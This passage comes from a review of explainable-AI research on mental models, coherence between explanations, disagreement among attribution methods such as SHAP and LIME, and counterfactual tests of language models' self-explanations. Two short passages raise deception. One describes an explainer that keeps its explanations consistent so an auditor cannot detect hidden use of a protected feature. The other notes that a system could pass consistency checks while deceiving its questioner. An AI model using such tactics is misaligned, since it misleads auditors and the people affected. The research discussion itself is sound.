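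They also concede that abilities may be only a sign of understanding, but the field needs a measurable sign. Researchers who take this approach risk requiring too little. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses it to set requirements for systems that explain themselves, and defines understanding as having "one or several" of the relevant abilities. Read literally, this definition means that a manager who can read the number ten already understands the ranking. We therefore learn little from a claim that users understand a system unless it specifies which ability they have.

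Understanding how the parts of a system connect and being able to use or change it usually go together. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", or knowing how to do something, and note that each can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by repeating a verse and lowering a counter until it reaches zero. A student with shallow comprehension knows that the verse repeats while the counter is above zero. With shallow enabledness, she can make the song start at 77. Deep comprehension lets her notice that the program will print "1 bottles", and deep enabledness lets her rearrange the code to fix it. She is unlikely to manage this unless she sees how the counter, the condition and the printed line depend on each other.

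### From explanation to mental model

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) judge an explanation by the mental model a person forms from it. Her mental model is what she believes about how the system works, and she uses it to predict the system's behaviour. The explanation succeeds if her mental model is coherent, meaning that she finds no contradiction between it and further observations of the system. An explanation with no internal contradictions can still fail this test if the system's behaviour contradicts the beliefs she formed from it.

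The process has five steps:

1. The explainee reads an explanation and forms a mental model.
2. She uses it to form an expectation about another case.
3. She observes what the system does in that case.
4. If the system does something else, she has found a contradiction, and she revises her mental model, perhaps with the help of another explanation.
5. She repeats this until she stops finding contradictions.

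The radiologist went through these steps when her colleague covered the corner marker and the flag disappeared. Jacovi and colleagues don't count such a contradiction as a failure. They regard the whole cycle as the explanation, so they think explanations should ideally be interactive. Elena has only one letter and no way to run the model, so she never gets past the second step.

### A car that hits a wall

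Jacovi and colleagues draw on research into how people explain each other's behaviour to describe what goes into a mental model. Their main example is a self-driving car that crashed into a wall. Debris on the car's camera had led the software to identify a 20 km/h speed limit sign as a 50 km/h sign, so the car was doing 50. It then hit a bump that nobody could have observed and went off the road.

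A person given this story can sort its parts into three kinds. The internal representation is how the software represented the situation, as a limit of 50 and a rule to stay within it. The causes of that representation are the sign, the camera and the debris. If any of these had been different, the software might have represented the limit differently. The bump is an external cause. Without it, the software would have made the same mistake and the car would still have been speeding but wouldn't have crashed.

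She also needs a contrast for each cause, either imaginary ("with a clean camera, the car would have identified the sign correctly") or real ("last week, with a clean camera, it drove down this road at 20").

If the accident report leaves something out, it can mislead the reader even though every sentence in it is true. If it omits the debris, she has to guess why the software got the sign wrong. She may decide that the software can't tell a 2 from a 5, and expect every car in the fleet to speed past every such sign, when a car with a clean camera would read the sign correctly. If the report mentions the debris but not the misidentified sign, she may suppose that the car couldn't detect the road at all. If it omits the bump, she may conclude that the software steered into the wall.

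People fill gaps in an explanation with what they already know, and this often works well. If a colleague is late and blames "traffic", the listener understands because she knows how traffic delays people. But her background knowledge may not apply to an AI system. Jacovi and colleagues point out that people tend to guess a system's internal representation by imagining what they would have thought in its place. They cite a study in which both AI students and non-experts did this, and the effect was stronger when the explanation was in ordinary language.

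Common explanation methods leave gaps of this kind too. The table adapts three examples from Jacovi and colleagues.

| Explanation | What it omits | A natural guess | What would contradict the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model classed a cat as a carnivore because it detected the concept "whiskers". | What in the picture triggered the concept | The cat's whiskers did. | The model also detects "whiskers" in long grass. |
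| The model rated "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive because of the word "Mexican". | What the model represents by the word | It represents a country. | Changing the word to "Indian" has no effect, but changing it to "fish" does. |
| A training picture of a tiger influenced the decision about the cat. | What the two pictures have in common for the model | Both animals belong to the cat family. | The model classes a lion, which has no stripes, as a non-carnivore. |

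A written self-explanation such as "because it has whiskers" gives a representation without its cause, as the "whiskers" concept does, although the technology behind the two is quite different.

### Is faithfulness necessary?

On this account, a faithful explanation helps the explainee reach a coherent mental model, but she might reach one without it. Jacovi and colleagues leave faithfulness out of the definition of success for two reasons. An explanation that is both completely faithful and readable is probably unrealistic for a complex model, and people routinely accept explanations from each other without any guarantee that they are correct. An explanation still shouldn't misdescribe what happened, but we have to tolerate some uncertainty about whether it does.

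One objection to the definition is that a false mental model can survive a few observations. Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants by postcode, and nearly everyone in the rejected postcodes has missed payments. A loan officer who wrongly thinks the model bases its decisions on missed payments could watch it all week without seeing anything to change her mind. The explanation that misled her would still count as a success under the definition.

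Jacovi and colleagues reply that coherence always depends on how much people search for contradictions. If people search long enough without finding one, they treat the explanation as correct enough. The loan officer had only a week, and a longer search might have exposed the mistake. Jacovi and colleagues think society or regulators should decide how much searching is enough.

They add that researchers who try to measure faithfulness mostly measure coherence instead. One common test checks how often a surrogate reproduces the complex model's outputs, so every mismatch is a contradiction. Another checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations. In forward simulation, people try to predict the outputs, and a wrong prediction reveals a contradiction but not its location. Researchers can check faithfulness more directly by planting a known cause, such as a watermark that always accompanies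 one label in the training data, and checking whether the explanation identifies it. But this tests faithfulness only on inputs that carry the watermark.

The reply fairly describes how testers have to work, since nobody has a complete and true account of a large network to compare explanations with, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The choice of cases can matter more than their number. The loan officer could check a thousand ordinary applications without finding her mistake, while ten from applicants with clean payment records in a rejected postcode would probably expose it. And if she wants to know whether the model discriminates by postcode, a mental model that predicts well but is wrong about the cause is inadequate, however long she searched.

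The definition also doesn't limit how she repairs her mental model. She could keep "it goes by missed payments" indefinitely by adding an exception for each surprise. Under Thagard's theory, this would make her model less coherent, because every extra assumption weakens an explanation's links. It might therefore be sensible for the definition to require simplicity as well.

### What a local explanation leaves open

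A local explanation concerns one output, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Elena's feature attribution is local. It shows that her debts subtracted 14 points from her score. She may wrongly infer that paying off half of them would add 7 points, or that anyone who owes €12,000 loses 14. The model might penalise debt heavily only in people who have missed payments, in which case Marek could owe the same amount and lose almost nothing.

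Jacovi and colleagues argue that people take local explanations to describe general behaviour, and that explaining is always partly an attempt to convey general rules. This seems right, since an explanation with no bearing on other cases would be useless for prediction. Elena has to extend her explanation to other cases, but nothing in it shows which cases it covers.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation does not specify. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79 per cent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that predicted chronic disease risk from measurements such as glucose, age and body mass index (BMI). About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree,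 which works through a series of yes-or-no questions.

Every participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and patient. For each type, they judged one statement that the explanation gave enough information to judge and one that it didn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The right answer for the second kind of statement was always "cannot infer".

| Type of explanation | Correct answers about what it conveyed | Example of a statement it left open |
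|---|---|---|
| Decision surface: a chart of how the prediction changes as two measurements vary | 85% | BMI and glucose matter most for this person. |
| Feature importance: a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall | 68% | Raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. |
| Counterfactual: the smallest change that would reverse the prediction | 53% | BMI and glucose matter most for this person. |
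| Model architecture: the equation or the tree itself | 50% | Blood pressure matters most for this person. |

Participants did much worse on the open statements. They scored highest with counterfactuals, at 39 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three answers. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was the correct answer for four. For example, the bar chart shows how heavily the model relies on insulin but not whether more insulin raises or lowers the risk, and most participants chose a direction anyway.

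Both models were simple enough to read in full, so Xuan and colleagues could ensure that every explanation was faithful. Readers still made mistakes because of what they added to the explanations, so a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee a good mental model.

Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate who was wrong. Those who were right about what an explanation conveyed were more confident than those who were wrong. But with the open statements, participants who misread the feature importance chart or the model architecture were significantly more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits. For the other two types of explanation, the difference was not significant.

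The study gives mixed evidence for the "double-edged sword" in its title, the claim that people most often misread the explanations they find easy. Participants understood more of what feature importance and decision surfaces conveyed than of what counterfactuals conveyed, but were worse at recognising what those two types left open. However, the model architecture was the hardest to follow, and participants were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two easy types. People who understood more of what the explanations conveyed also didn't do significantly worse on the statements the explanations left open. A clear explanation therefore doesn't protect readers from inferring too much from it, but the study doesn't establish that clarity is the cause. Some participants may also have avoided "cannot infer" because they expected a quiz question to have an answer.

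Psychologists call a more general form of this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, after they asked people to explain how everyday objects work and found that participants had systematically overrated their understanding. People often wrongly think they know how pedals drive a bicycle or how a helicopter gets off the ground. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion in explainable AI, where users overestimated how much they had learnt from local feature attributions.

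A coherent explanation may make people think they understand more than they do. "The pedals turn the chain and the chain turns the wheel" contains no contradiction, and people don't notice what it leaves out until they have to draw the chain. Similarly, asking Elena to predict what the model would do with Marek's application would reveal more about her understanding than asking her whether she understood her letter.

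### Pairing explanations

The bank could warn Elena that her scores apply only to her, but Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that no warning could list everything an explanation leaves open. People who explore the model freely may also never come across what they need. Xuan and colleagues propose pairing an explanation with a complementary one that supplies the missing information readers are most likely to guess wrongly.

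Suppose a model predicts that a man has a high risk of a heart attack, and a feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most. He may conclude that lowering his cholesterol would be enough to change the prediction, but the attribution doesn't show whether it would. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change it. If he saw only the counterfactual, he might think blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the attribution shows that cholesterol does.

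A good partner explanation adds new information, can offer a broader or more detailed view, and repeats little. It must also share enough context with the original explanation for the reader to combine them, which Xuan and colleagues call "coherency". This requires more than the absence of contradiction. For instance, they think a counterfactual pairs poorly with a global ranking of features, because the counterfactual is about a single person and the ranking is about everybody. The 2023 study suggested pairing counterfactuals with feature importance, and the later proposal favours a local attribution for the same person.

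The information gained by adding a second explanation Y to an original explanation X can be written as IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y), where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X; Y) is how much of it X already conveys. Suppose Y contains 6 units. If 5 of them overlap with X, the gain is only 1, and the reader does a lot of extra work to learn little that is new. If none overlap, the gain is 6, but the reader may not see how the two explanations relate. An overlap of 2 gives a gain of 4 and leaves some shared content to connect them. The overlap should therefore be small but above zero.

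These numbers are only illustrative, because Xuan and colleagues don't provide a common unit for comparing a bar chart with a sentence. They had also not yet tested whether the pairs reduce misunderstanding. The two explanations in a pair can fit together well and still omit the same factor. For example, if the bank leaves postcode out of the features it reports, neither Elena's attribution nor her counterfactual will include it.

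## Coherence between explanations of different cases

If Elena compares letters with Marek, she will expect the bank to explain why her recent move counted against her but his didn't count against him. Simon Myers and Nick Chater defend this expectation in *Interactive explainability* (2024). As Dix and colleagues summarise the argument, people treat an explanation as a commitment about what the person giving it will say and do later. If someone says she chose her lunch because she prefers sausages to poultry, her friends will expect her to choose sausages next time. People rely on such commitments to trust each other and cooperate, and Myers and Chater think AI explanations should carry them too.

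They don't think this requires opening up the model. The human brain is also a black box, so they propose that an AI system need only be as explainable as a person, able to justify and defend its actions coherently when questioned. In an article for Warwick Business School, they add that people often make up reasons for their choices afterwards without realising it. Human explanations are still useful because listeners challenge them and check them for consistency over time ("but yesterday you said the opposite"). They also warn that a system could pass every such check and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive its questioner.

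### Fixed and changed models

Dix and colleagues write d_X for a system's decision about an input X, and e_X for its explanation. An explanation of X often implies something about another input Y, and they write this implication as e_X[Y]. They use ≁ to mean "apparently contradicts" and ∼ to mean no apparent contradiction. In the table, X is Elena and Y is a later applicant.

| Model | Conflict | Notation | Example |
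|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A decision conflicts with an earlier explanation. | d_Y ≁ e_X[Y] | Elena's letter blames her two missed payments. The bank then approves someone who has missed three. |
| Fixed | The decisions agree but the explanations conflict. | d_Y ∼ e_X[Y], but e_X ≁ e_Y | The bank refuses the later applicant too, but his letter calls his missed payments harmless and blames his short employment. |
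| Changed | The decision about the same input changes. | d′_X ≠ d_X | After retraining, the model approves Elena's original application. |
| Changed | The decision stays the same but its explanation changes. | d′_X = d_X, but e′_X ≁ e_X | The retrained model still refuses Elena, but now her letter blames only her debts. |

A new explanation can also conflict with an old decision. Suppose a bank refuses Elena, who earns €30,000, and later approves someone else "because he earns over €25,000". Elena can then ask why it refused her. A bank that only checks whether its decisions match its earlier explanations will miss cases where the decisions are consistent but the reasons for them conflict.

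When a bank replaces its model, the explanation of a decision may well change even if the decision does not. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the SHAP attributions of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the two models' rankings of features had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means identical order. Models of the same type agreed much more than models of different types. In a linear model, the SHAP score for a feature is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by the same amount. A model built from decision trees can lower the score for missed payments only when the applicant has heavy debts. The two models could therefore have different but accurate explanations for the same refusal, because they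 reach it in different ways.

### Justified exceptions

An apparent contradiction may have a good reason. The man who praised a Fiat for being small and later wanted a Humvee may need to park at work. *Cheat Mastermind and Explainable AI* (Dix, 2024) gives the example of someone who prefers sausages but eats turkey at Christmas because it is traditional. Other contradictions reveal a fault in the model, which may generalise poorly, or in the explanation method, which may involve chance and give different reasons in different runs.

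Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, handle exceptions by treating an explanation as a commitment that holds only until a more specific one overrides it. Suppose a bank approves one applicant under the rule "approve people who earn over €40,000", then refuses another, who earns €60,000, under the rule "refuse people who earn over €40,000 but have missed more than three payments". A reader who applies both rules to the second applicant gets two different decisions, which the paper defines as inconsistency. But the refusal rule is more specific, because everyone who fits it also fits the approval rule. If the reader always applies the most specific rule, the contradiction disappears.

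A bank could excuse any contradiction between its explanations by inventing a narrower rule. Paulino-Passos and Toni discuss a property that limits this, cautious monotonicity, which requires that when a decision turns out as the reader expected, she can keep her other expectations. Suppose she knows only the rule for approval, and expects the bank to approve both Nadia, who earns €60,000 in a permanent job, and Leo, who earns the same on a temporary contract. The bank approves Nadia, but her letter adds that it refuses people on such salaries if their jobs are temporary. This violates cautious monotonicity, because the reader must now expect the bank to refuse Leo even though it decided Nadia's case as she expected. Paulino-Passos and Toni leave open which explanation methods have this property and how much it matters to users.

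They also consider an explainer that remembers its earlier explanations in order to mislead. They cite Merrer and Trédan, who argued that a single local explanation can always hide the use of a protected feature such as ethnicity, but that an auditor can make many queries and look for contradictions. An explainer with a memory could avoid contradicting itself. Consistency is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the system can look up its earlier explanations.

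### Why short explanations conflict

Suppose a bank writes to Omar that it refused him because his income is low, and to Ines that it approved her because she has no debt. Each explanation is plausible on its own. But Ruth has a low income and no debt, so Omar's letter implies that the bank will refuse her and Ines's implies that it will approve her.

*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) states an axiom that rules this out. The paper studies explanations that list facts about an input sufficient for the decision. Its coherence axiom requires that when two inputs get different decisions, no possible input fits both explanations. Let κ be the classifier, E an explanation of x, and E′ an explanation of x′. If κ(x) ≠ κ(x′), then E ∪ E′ must be inconsistent, meaning that E and E′ give different values to at least one feature. "Low income"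 and "high income" satisfy the axiom, but "low income" and "no debt" violate it because both can be true of Ruth.

Checking every possible applicant is usually impractical, so many explainers work from a sample of decisions. Suppose the sample contains three.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Low | Yes | Refuse |
| Ines | High | No | Approve |
| Sam | High | Yes | Refer to a loan officer |

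Amgoud and colleagues prove that no explainer that works from a sample can always have all four of these properties:

- Feasibility: an explanation contains only facts that are true of the applicant.
- Success: every applicant gets at least one explanation.
- Coherence: explanations of different decisions can't both fit the same possible applicant.
- Irreducibility: an explanation contains no unnecessary facts. If we remove any fact, the rest also fits someone in the sample who got a different decision.

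Their proof uses a case with the same structure as this one. By feasibility, Omar's letter can cite his low income, his debts or both. Citing only his debts violates coherence, because Sam has debts too and his own explanation must also be true of him, so he would fit the explanations of two different decisions. Citing both facts violates irreducibility, because a low income is enough to distinguish Omar from the others in the sample. Omar's letter can therefore cite only "low income". By the same reasoning, Ines's letter can cite only "no debt". Success requires the bank to send both letters, and Ruth fits both, so coherence fails.

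The proof requires Sam's case. Without it, the bank could cite Omar's low income and Ines's high income, and the two letters would be short and coherent.

The bank has to give up one of the properties. Amgoud and colleagues recommend giving up irreducibility, because legislators require explanations and incoherent ones can be wrong. They describe three explainers that keep coherence, success and feasibility.

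The trivial explainer gives the whole application as the explanation. No two applications are identical, so these explanations are coherent, but Omar learns nothing from them. The irrefutable explainer keeps only explanations that conflict with no other explanation valid in the sample. Here it discards "low income" and "no debt", so every letter again lists both facts. The surrogate explainer explains a substitute model, such as a decision tree, that matches all the decisions in the sample.

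Amgoud and colleagues compare the explainers on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each. Short explanations might say that an antelope is a mammal because it gives milk and a crow is a bird because it has feathers. These explanations conflict because they would make an imaginary animal with both features a mammal and a bird. The irrefutable explainer avoids the conflict, but its explanation of the antelope lists 14 of the 16 features. The surrogate explainer also avoids the conflict, using only "gives milk" for the antelope and "no milk, has feathers" for the crow.

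The coherence of the surrogate explainer, which looks like the best compromise, comes partly from an arbitrary choice between decision trees. One tree might test debt first and approve everyone without any, including Ruth. Another might test income first and refuse everyone with a low income, including Ruth. Both trees match the decisions on Omar, Ines and Sam and produce coherent letters, but at least one mispredicts the bank model's decision on Ruth. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate's explanations may not hold for the original model outside the sample.

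Missing information causes the conflict. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) reports that explanations based on every possible input are coherent, and that explainers lose this property when they use a dataset instead. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are over a billion possible applicants, but the bank can learn from a conflict without checking them all. If it runs the model on Ruth's application, either decision will show that at least one of the two letters doesn't give a sufficient reason. The bank can therefore use the incoherence to choose which test to run, whereas a surrogate could hide the need for that test.

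### Four remedies

Dix and colleagues propose four ways to deal with a conflict between a new case and an earlier explanation. Suppose the bank tells Omar that it refused him because of his low income, and then approves Ruth.

The system could highlight the inconsistency by telling Ruth that her case is different from his. To do this, it has to store its past explanations and check new decisions against them. FRANK, a system for training models interactively, similarly checks the labels people give to new examples against rules based on earlier ones. But telling Ruth that the cases differ doesn't explain why they do.

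The bank could also explain the inconsistency. It might search the training data for someone who resembles both Omar and Ruth but whose outcome contradicts Omar's letter, such as a person with a low income and tiny debts who repaid in full. This example would show that low income isn't always a good reason for refusal, but not that the model approved Ruth because of such examples.

A third option is to constrain later versions of the model to agree with past explanations. Dix compares this to "Cheat Mastermind", a variant he imagined of the game Mastermind. In the original game, one player hides a row of coloured pegs and scores the other player's guesses. In Dix's variant, the hider may change the pegs during the game, provided the new arrangement fits every score given so far. Similarly, the bank could retrain its model as long as the new version still fits every letter. One method is to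 generate artificial applicants who resemble Omar, label them as his letter implies, and add them to the training data.

Finally, the bank could ensure consistency by using its old explanations as rules. Dix and colleagues' algorithm does this by building a list of patches, each consisting of a rule and the region of similar inputs where it applies.

1. Start with the original model and no patches.
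2. When a new applicant arrives, look for a patch whose region includes her.
3. If there is one, use its rule to make the decision and explain it.
4. If there isn't, let the model decide and explain. Turn the explanation into a rule, choose a region around the applicant, and save both as a new patch.

Overlapping regions cause problems. If Ruth is similar enough to both Omar and Ines, her loan is refused under one patch and approved under the other. If the program uses the oldest matching patch, the result depends on whether Omar or Ines applied first. Dix and colleagues note that the system needs either a further rule to choose between patches or a way to redraw their boundaries. Even if her loan were approved under both patches, the reasons would differ, so the overlap would still need attention.

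The system also needs a measure of how similar two applicants are. Dix and colleagues suggest calculating the distance between applicants X and Y as d(X, Y) = Σ w_f (X_f − Y_f)², where X_f and Y_f are their values for feature f, and the weight w_f is that feature's importance in the explanation. Differences in features with low importance hardly affect the distance.

An unfaithful explanation can produce both a wrong rule and a wrong region. Suppose Elena's letter attributes her refusal to missed payments and debts and gives her postcode a weight of 0, but the model based its decision on her postcode. An applicant with the same record in another postcode is then at a distance of 0 from her. If 50 such people apply, the model might have approved them all, but the bank refuses them all under the patch. If those 50 would have repaid, the bank has made 51 bad refusals, including Elena's.

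The new letters are coherent with each other and with Elena's. They are also faithful, because the rule about missed payments and debts decided those 50 cases. The algorithm has made a false explanation true by changing the decisions to match it. Retraining the model won't correct the error while the patch remains, because the patch bypasses the model. Constraining the model can also preserve an error, since the artificial training examples would carry Elena's false explanation into the next version.

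Highlighting and explaining don't change the decisions, so someone can still investigate the conflict. Reusing explanations might still be worthwhile if a person checked each rule first, because applicants could then predict how the bank would treat them. But the algorithm automatically turns every explanation into a rule.

### When attribution methods disagree about one output

Explanations of a single decision can also conflict if the bank runs two attribution methods on it. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They mostly ignored differences in the raw scores, which mean different things in different methods, and compared the top features, their order, and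 whether each counted for or against the outcome.

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Suppose SHAP ranks the causes of Elena's refusal as missed payments, debts and income, while LIME ranks them as debts, missed payments and her recent move. Two of the top three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.

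They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted the risk scores of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, had a rank correlation of 0.90 on regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on pixels.

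Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, most of whom had used explanation methods in their work, and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants justified 33 per cent of their choices by the theory behind a method or how recent it was, and 32 per cent by how well the explanation matched their intuition, so they resolved many of the conflicts by plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used their own rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring fidelity.

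Often there is no single right answer, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see. For example, SHAP has to estimate the model's output when a feature's value is missing. It can fill in the value from any applicant, or only from applicants who match Elena on the features that aren't missing.

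Suppose the bank's model subtracts 20 points from everyone in Elena's district and ignores missed payments. Half of all applicants live there, and they are exactly the ones who have missed payments. The average deduction is 10 points, so Elena's score is 10 points below average, and SHAP has to divide those 10 points between the two features.

| How SHAP fills in missing values | District | Missed payments |
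|---|---|---|
| From any applicant | −10 | 0 |
| From matching applicants | −5 | −5 |

With matching applicants, Elena's missed payments indicate where she lives, so they receive half the attribution. She wants to know whether the model penalises her district or her missed payments, and the top row is clearly better for that, although Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which attribution is correct is usually the wrong question. A bank that finds two attributions in conflict should therefore check what each one measures before concluding that either is wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) presents a related approach that searches for regions of the input space where explanations with different assumptions agree.

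Even a single method can give different explanations of the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on the same model and the same confident loan refusal. One run attributed the refusal to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the other to savings, the current account and credit history. The results differed because SHAP usually fills in missing values from a random sample, here of 100 people. This example is illustrative rather than average, but the researchers found substantial variation across several datasets and models, including for high-confidence predictions. They advise treating one run as a draw from a distribution. If Elena's bank sends her the result of a single run, the main reason it gives her for the refusal may depend partly on chance.

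Explanations that agree across runs aren't necessarily accurate. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the random sample with a summary of typical cases reduced the variation, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. Noise can also make explanations look stable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how attributions change when a model receives ages in bands instead of exact years. LIME's scores mostly changed less than they did when the researchers simply reran it. This could mean that LIME is robust to the change, or that its random variation, 2.5 to 4.6 times as large as SHAP's, hides a real effect.

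Agreement between methods is still useful. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares two versions of SHAP with LIME on loan data, treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that it is correct. Analysts can use disagreement to decide where to look more closely. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are more different. Krishna and colleagues found that Gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but that methods from different pairs often disagreed strongly. SmoothGrad averages the results of Gradient over slightly altered inputs, so agreement between those two adds little independent evidence.

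Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This changes the model itself and might make it easier to explain. But agreement that developers have trained for is much weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

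## Coherence between a model's explanations and its behaviour

Two explanation methods can give the same reason for the bank's refusal of Elena and both be wrong. A more direct check is to change her application, run the model again and compare the result with what a reader of her letter would expect. Researchers call this counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the predictor may see an explanation of the same input whose output they have to predict, which can give the answer away. Counterfactual simulation reduces this problem because the predictor uses the explanation of one input to predict the outputs for others.

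### How the test works

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. The bank's model refuses Elena, and her letter blames her two missed payments.
2. Researchers write or find altered versions of the input, known as counterfactuals. One is Elena's application with a clean payment record.
3. A predictor, either a person or another model, reads the original input, the answer and the explanation, and predicts the answer to each counterfactual. Here the obvious prediction is approval.
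4. Researchers run the model on the counterfactuals and count the correct predictions.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) was the first paper to apply this test to language models' free-form explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it said that it isn't. The explanation was logical and factually correct, but it still gave readers a wrong mental model of GPT-4.

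People don't always agree on what an explanation implies. Given a model's explanation that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80, some annotators thought they could predict its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model seemed to compare lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to make a prediction only if the explanation, together with common sense, entails an answer. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can use chopsticks, but "Omnivores can eat meat" entails nothing about chopsticks, so the question of whether pigs can use them is excluded from the test.

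They gave each explanation two scores, precision and generality. Precision is the share of the remaining counterfactuals on which the model answers as the annotator predicted. If Elena's letter entails an answer for ten altered applications and the model answers as predicted on eight, the letter's precision is 0.8. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those counterfactuals, so an explanation scores higher if it entails answers for more varied cases.

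### Plausible explanations and predictable behaviour

On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. It made no clear difference whether a model wrote its reasoning before the answer or explained the answer afterwards. The test detects bad explanations, since precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent when Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen.

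They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, based on factual correctness and logical coherence. The correlation between these ratings and precision was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on how it was calculated. Noisy ratings can't account for this, because different people's ratings correlated with each other at almost 0.4. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour any easier to predict.

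However, Chen and colleagues calculated the correlation across four explanations for each question and then averaged over questions. The result shows that plausibility doesn't help in choosing between those four. All four may have been fairly sensible, so the result doesn't show that a bizarre explanation is as good a guide as a sensible one.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could explain their decisions by editing the input so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits focused more on the evidence that people considered important, so plausibility and faithfulness improved together. But a prompt that guided the models with rationales made their edits more human-like and less likely to change the decision. Plausibility may therefore be a more reliable sign of faithfulness when it comes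 from a better model than when it comes from prompting.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

A precision of 80 per cent is hard to interpret by itself, because a predictor might do equally well without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore have each predictor answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. They call their measure normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

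NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a loan officer predicts the bank model's decisions on 100 altered applications. She gets 80 right without the letters and 86 with them. That is 6 fewer mistakes than her original 20, so NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. A rise from 50 to 56 would give only 0.12, because she would have started with 50 mistakes instead of 20. A fall from 80 to 74 would give −0.30.

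Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025, on 7,000 question-counterfactual pairs. Most questions described a person in a few phrases and asked for a judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit. The counterfactuals for these questions were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. The predictors were five language models, not people, and four of them were also among the 18 tested.

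Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models by 4 to 11 percentage points (an NSG of 11 to 37 per cent). For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent.

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they wrongly expected a different answer in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 12 to 20 per cent. The two strongest predictors had less of this bias and gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The gain therefore depends on how badly the predictor does without explanations, as well as on how good the explanation is.

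To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much as a model's own, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations improved predictions more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently she had joined, while Claude cited a combination of her salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed her details to show more education and a longer time at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors anticipated the model's new answer correctly when they read its own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

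Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage of a model's own explanations is consistent but small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models' explanations, so explanations from other models provided almost nine tenths of the benefit. In the other families, that share was even higher.

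Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rates. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

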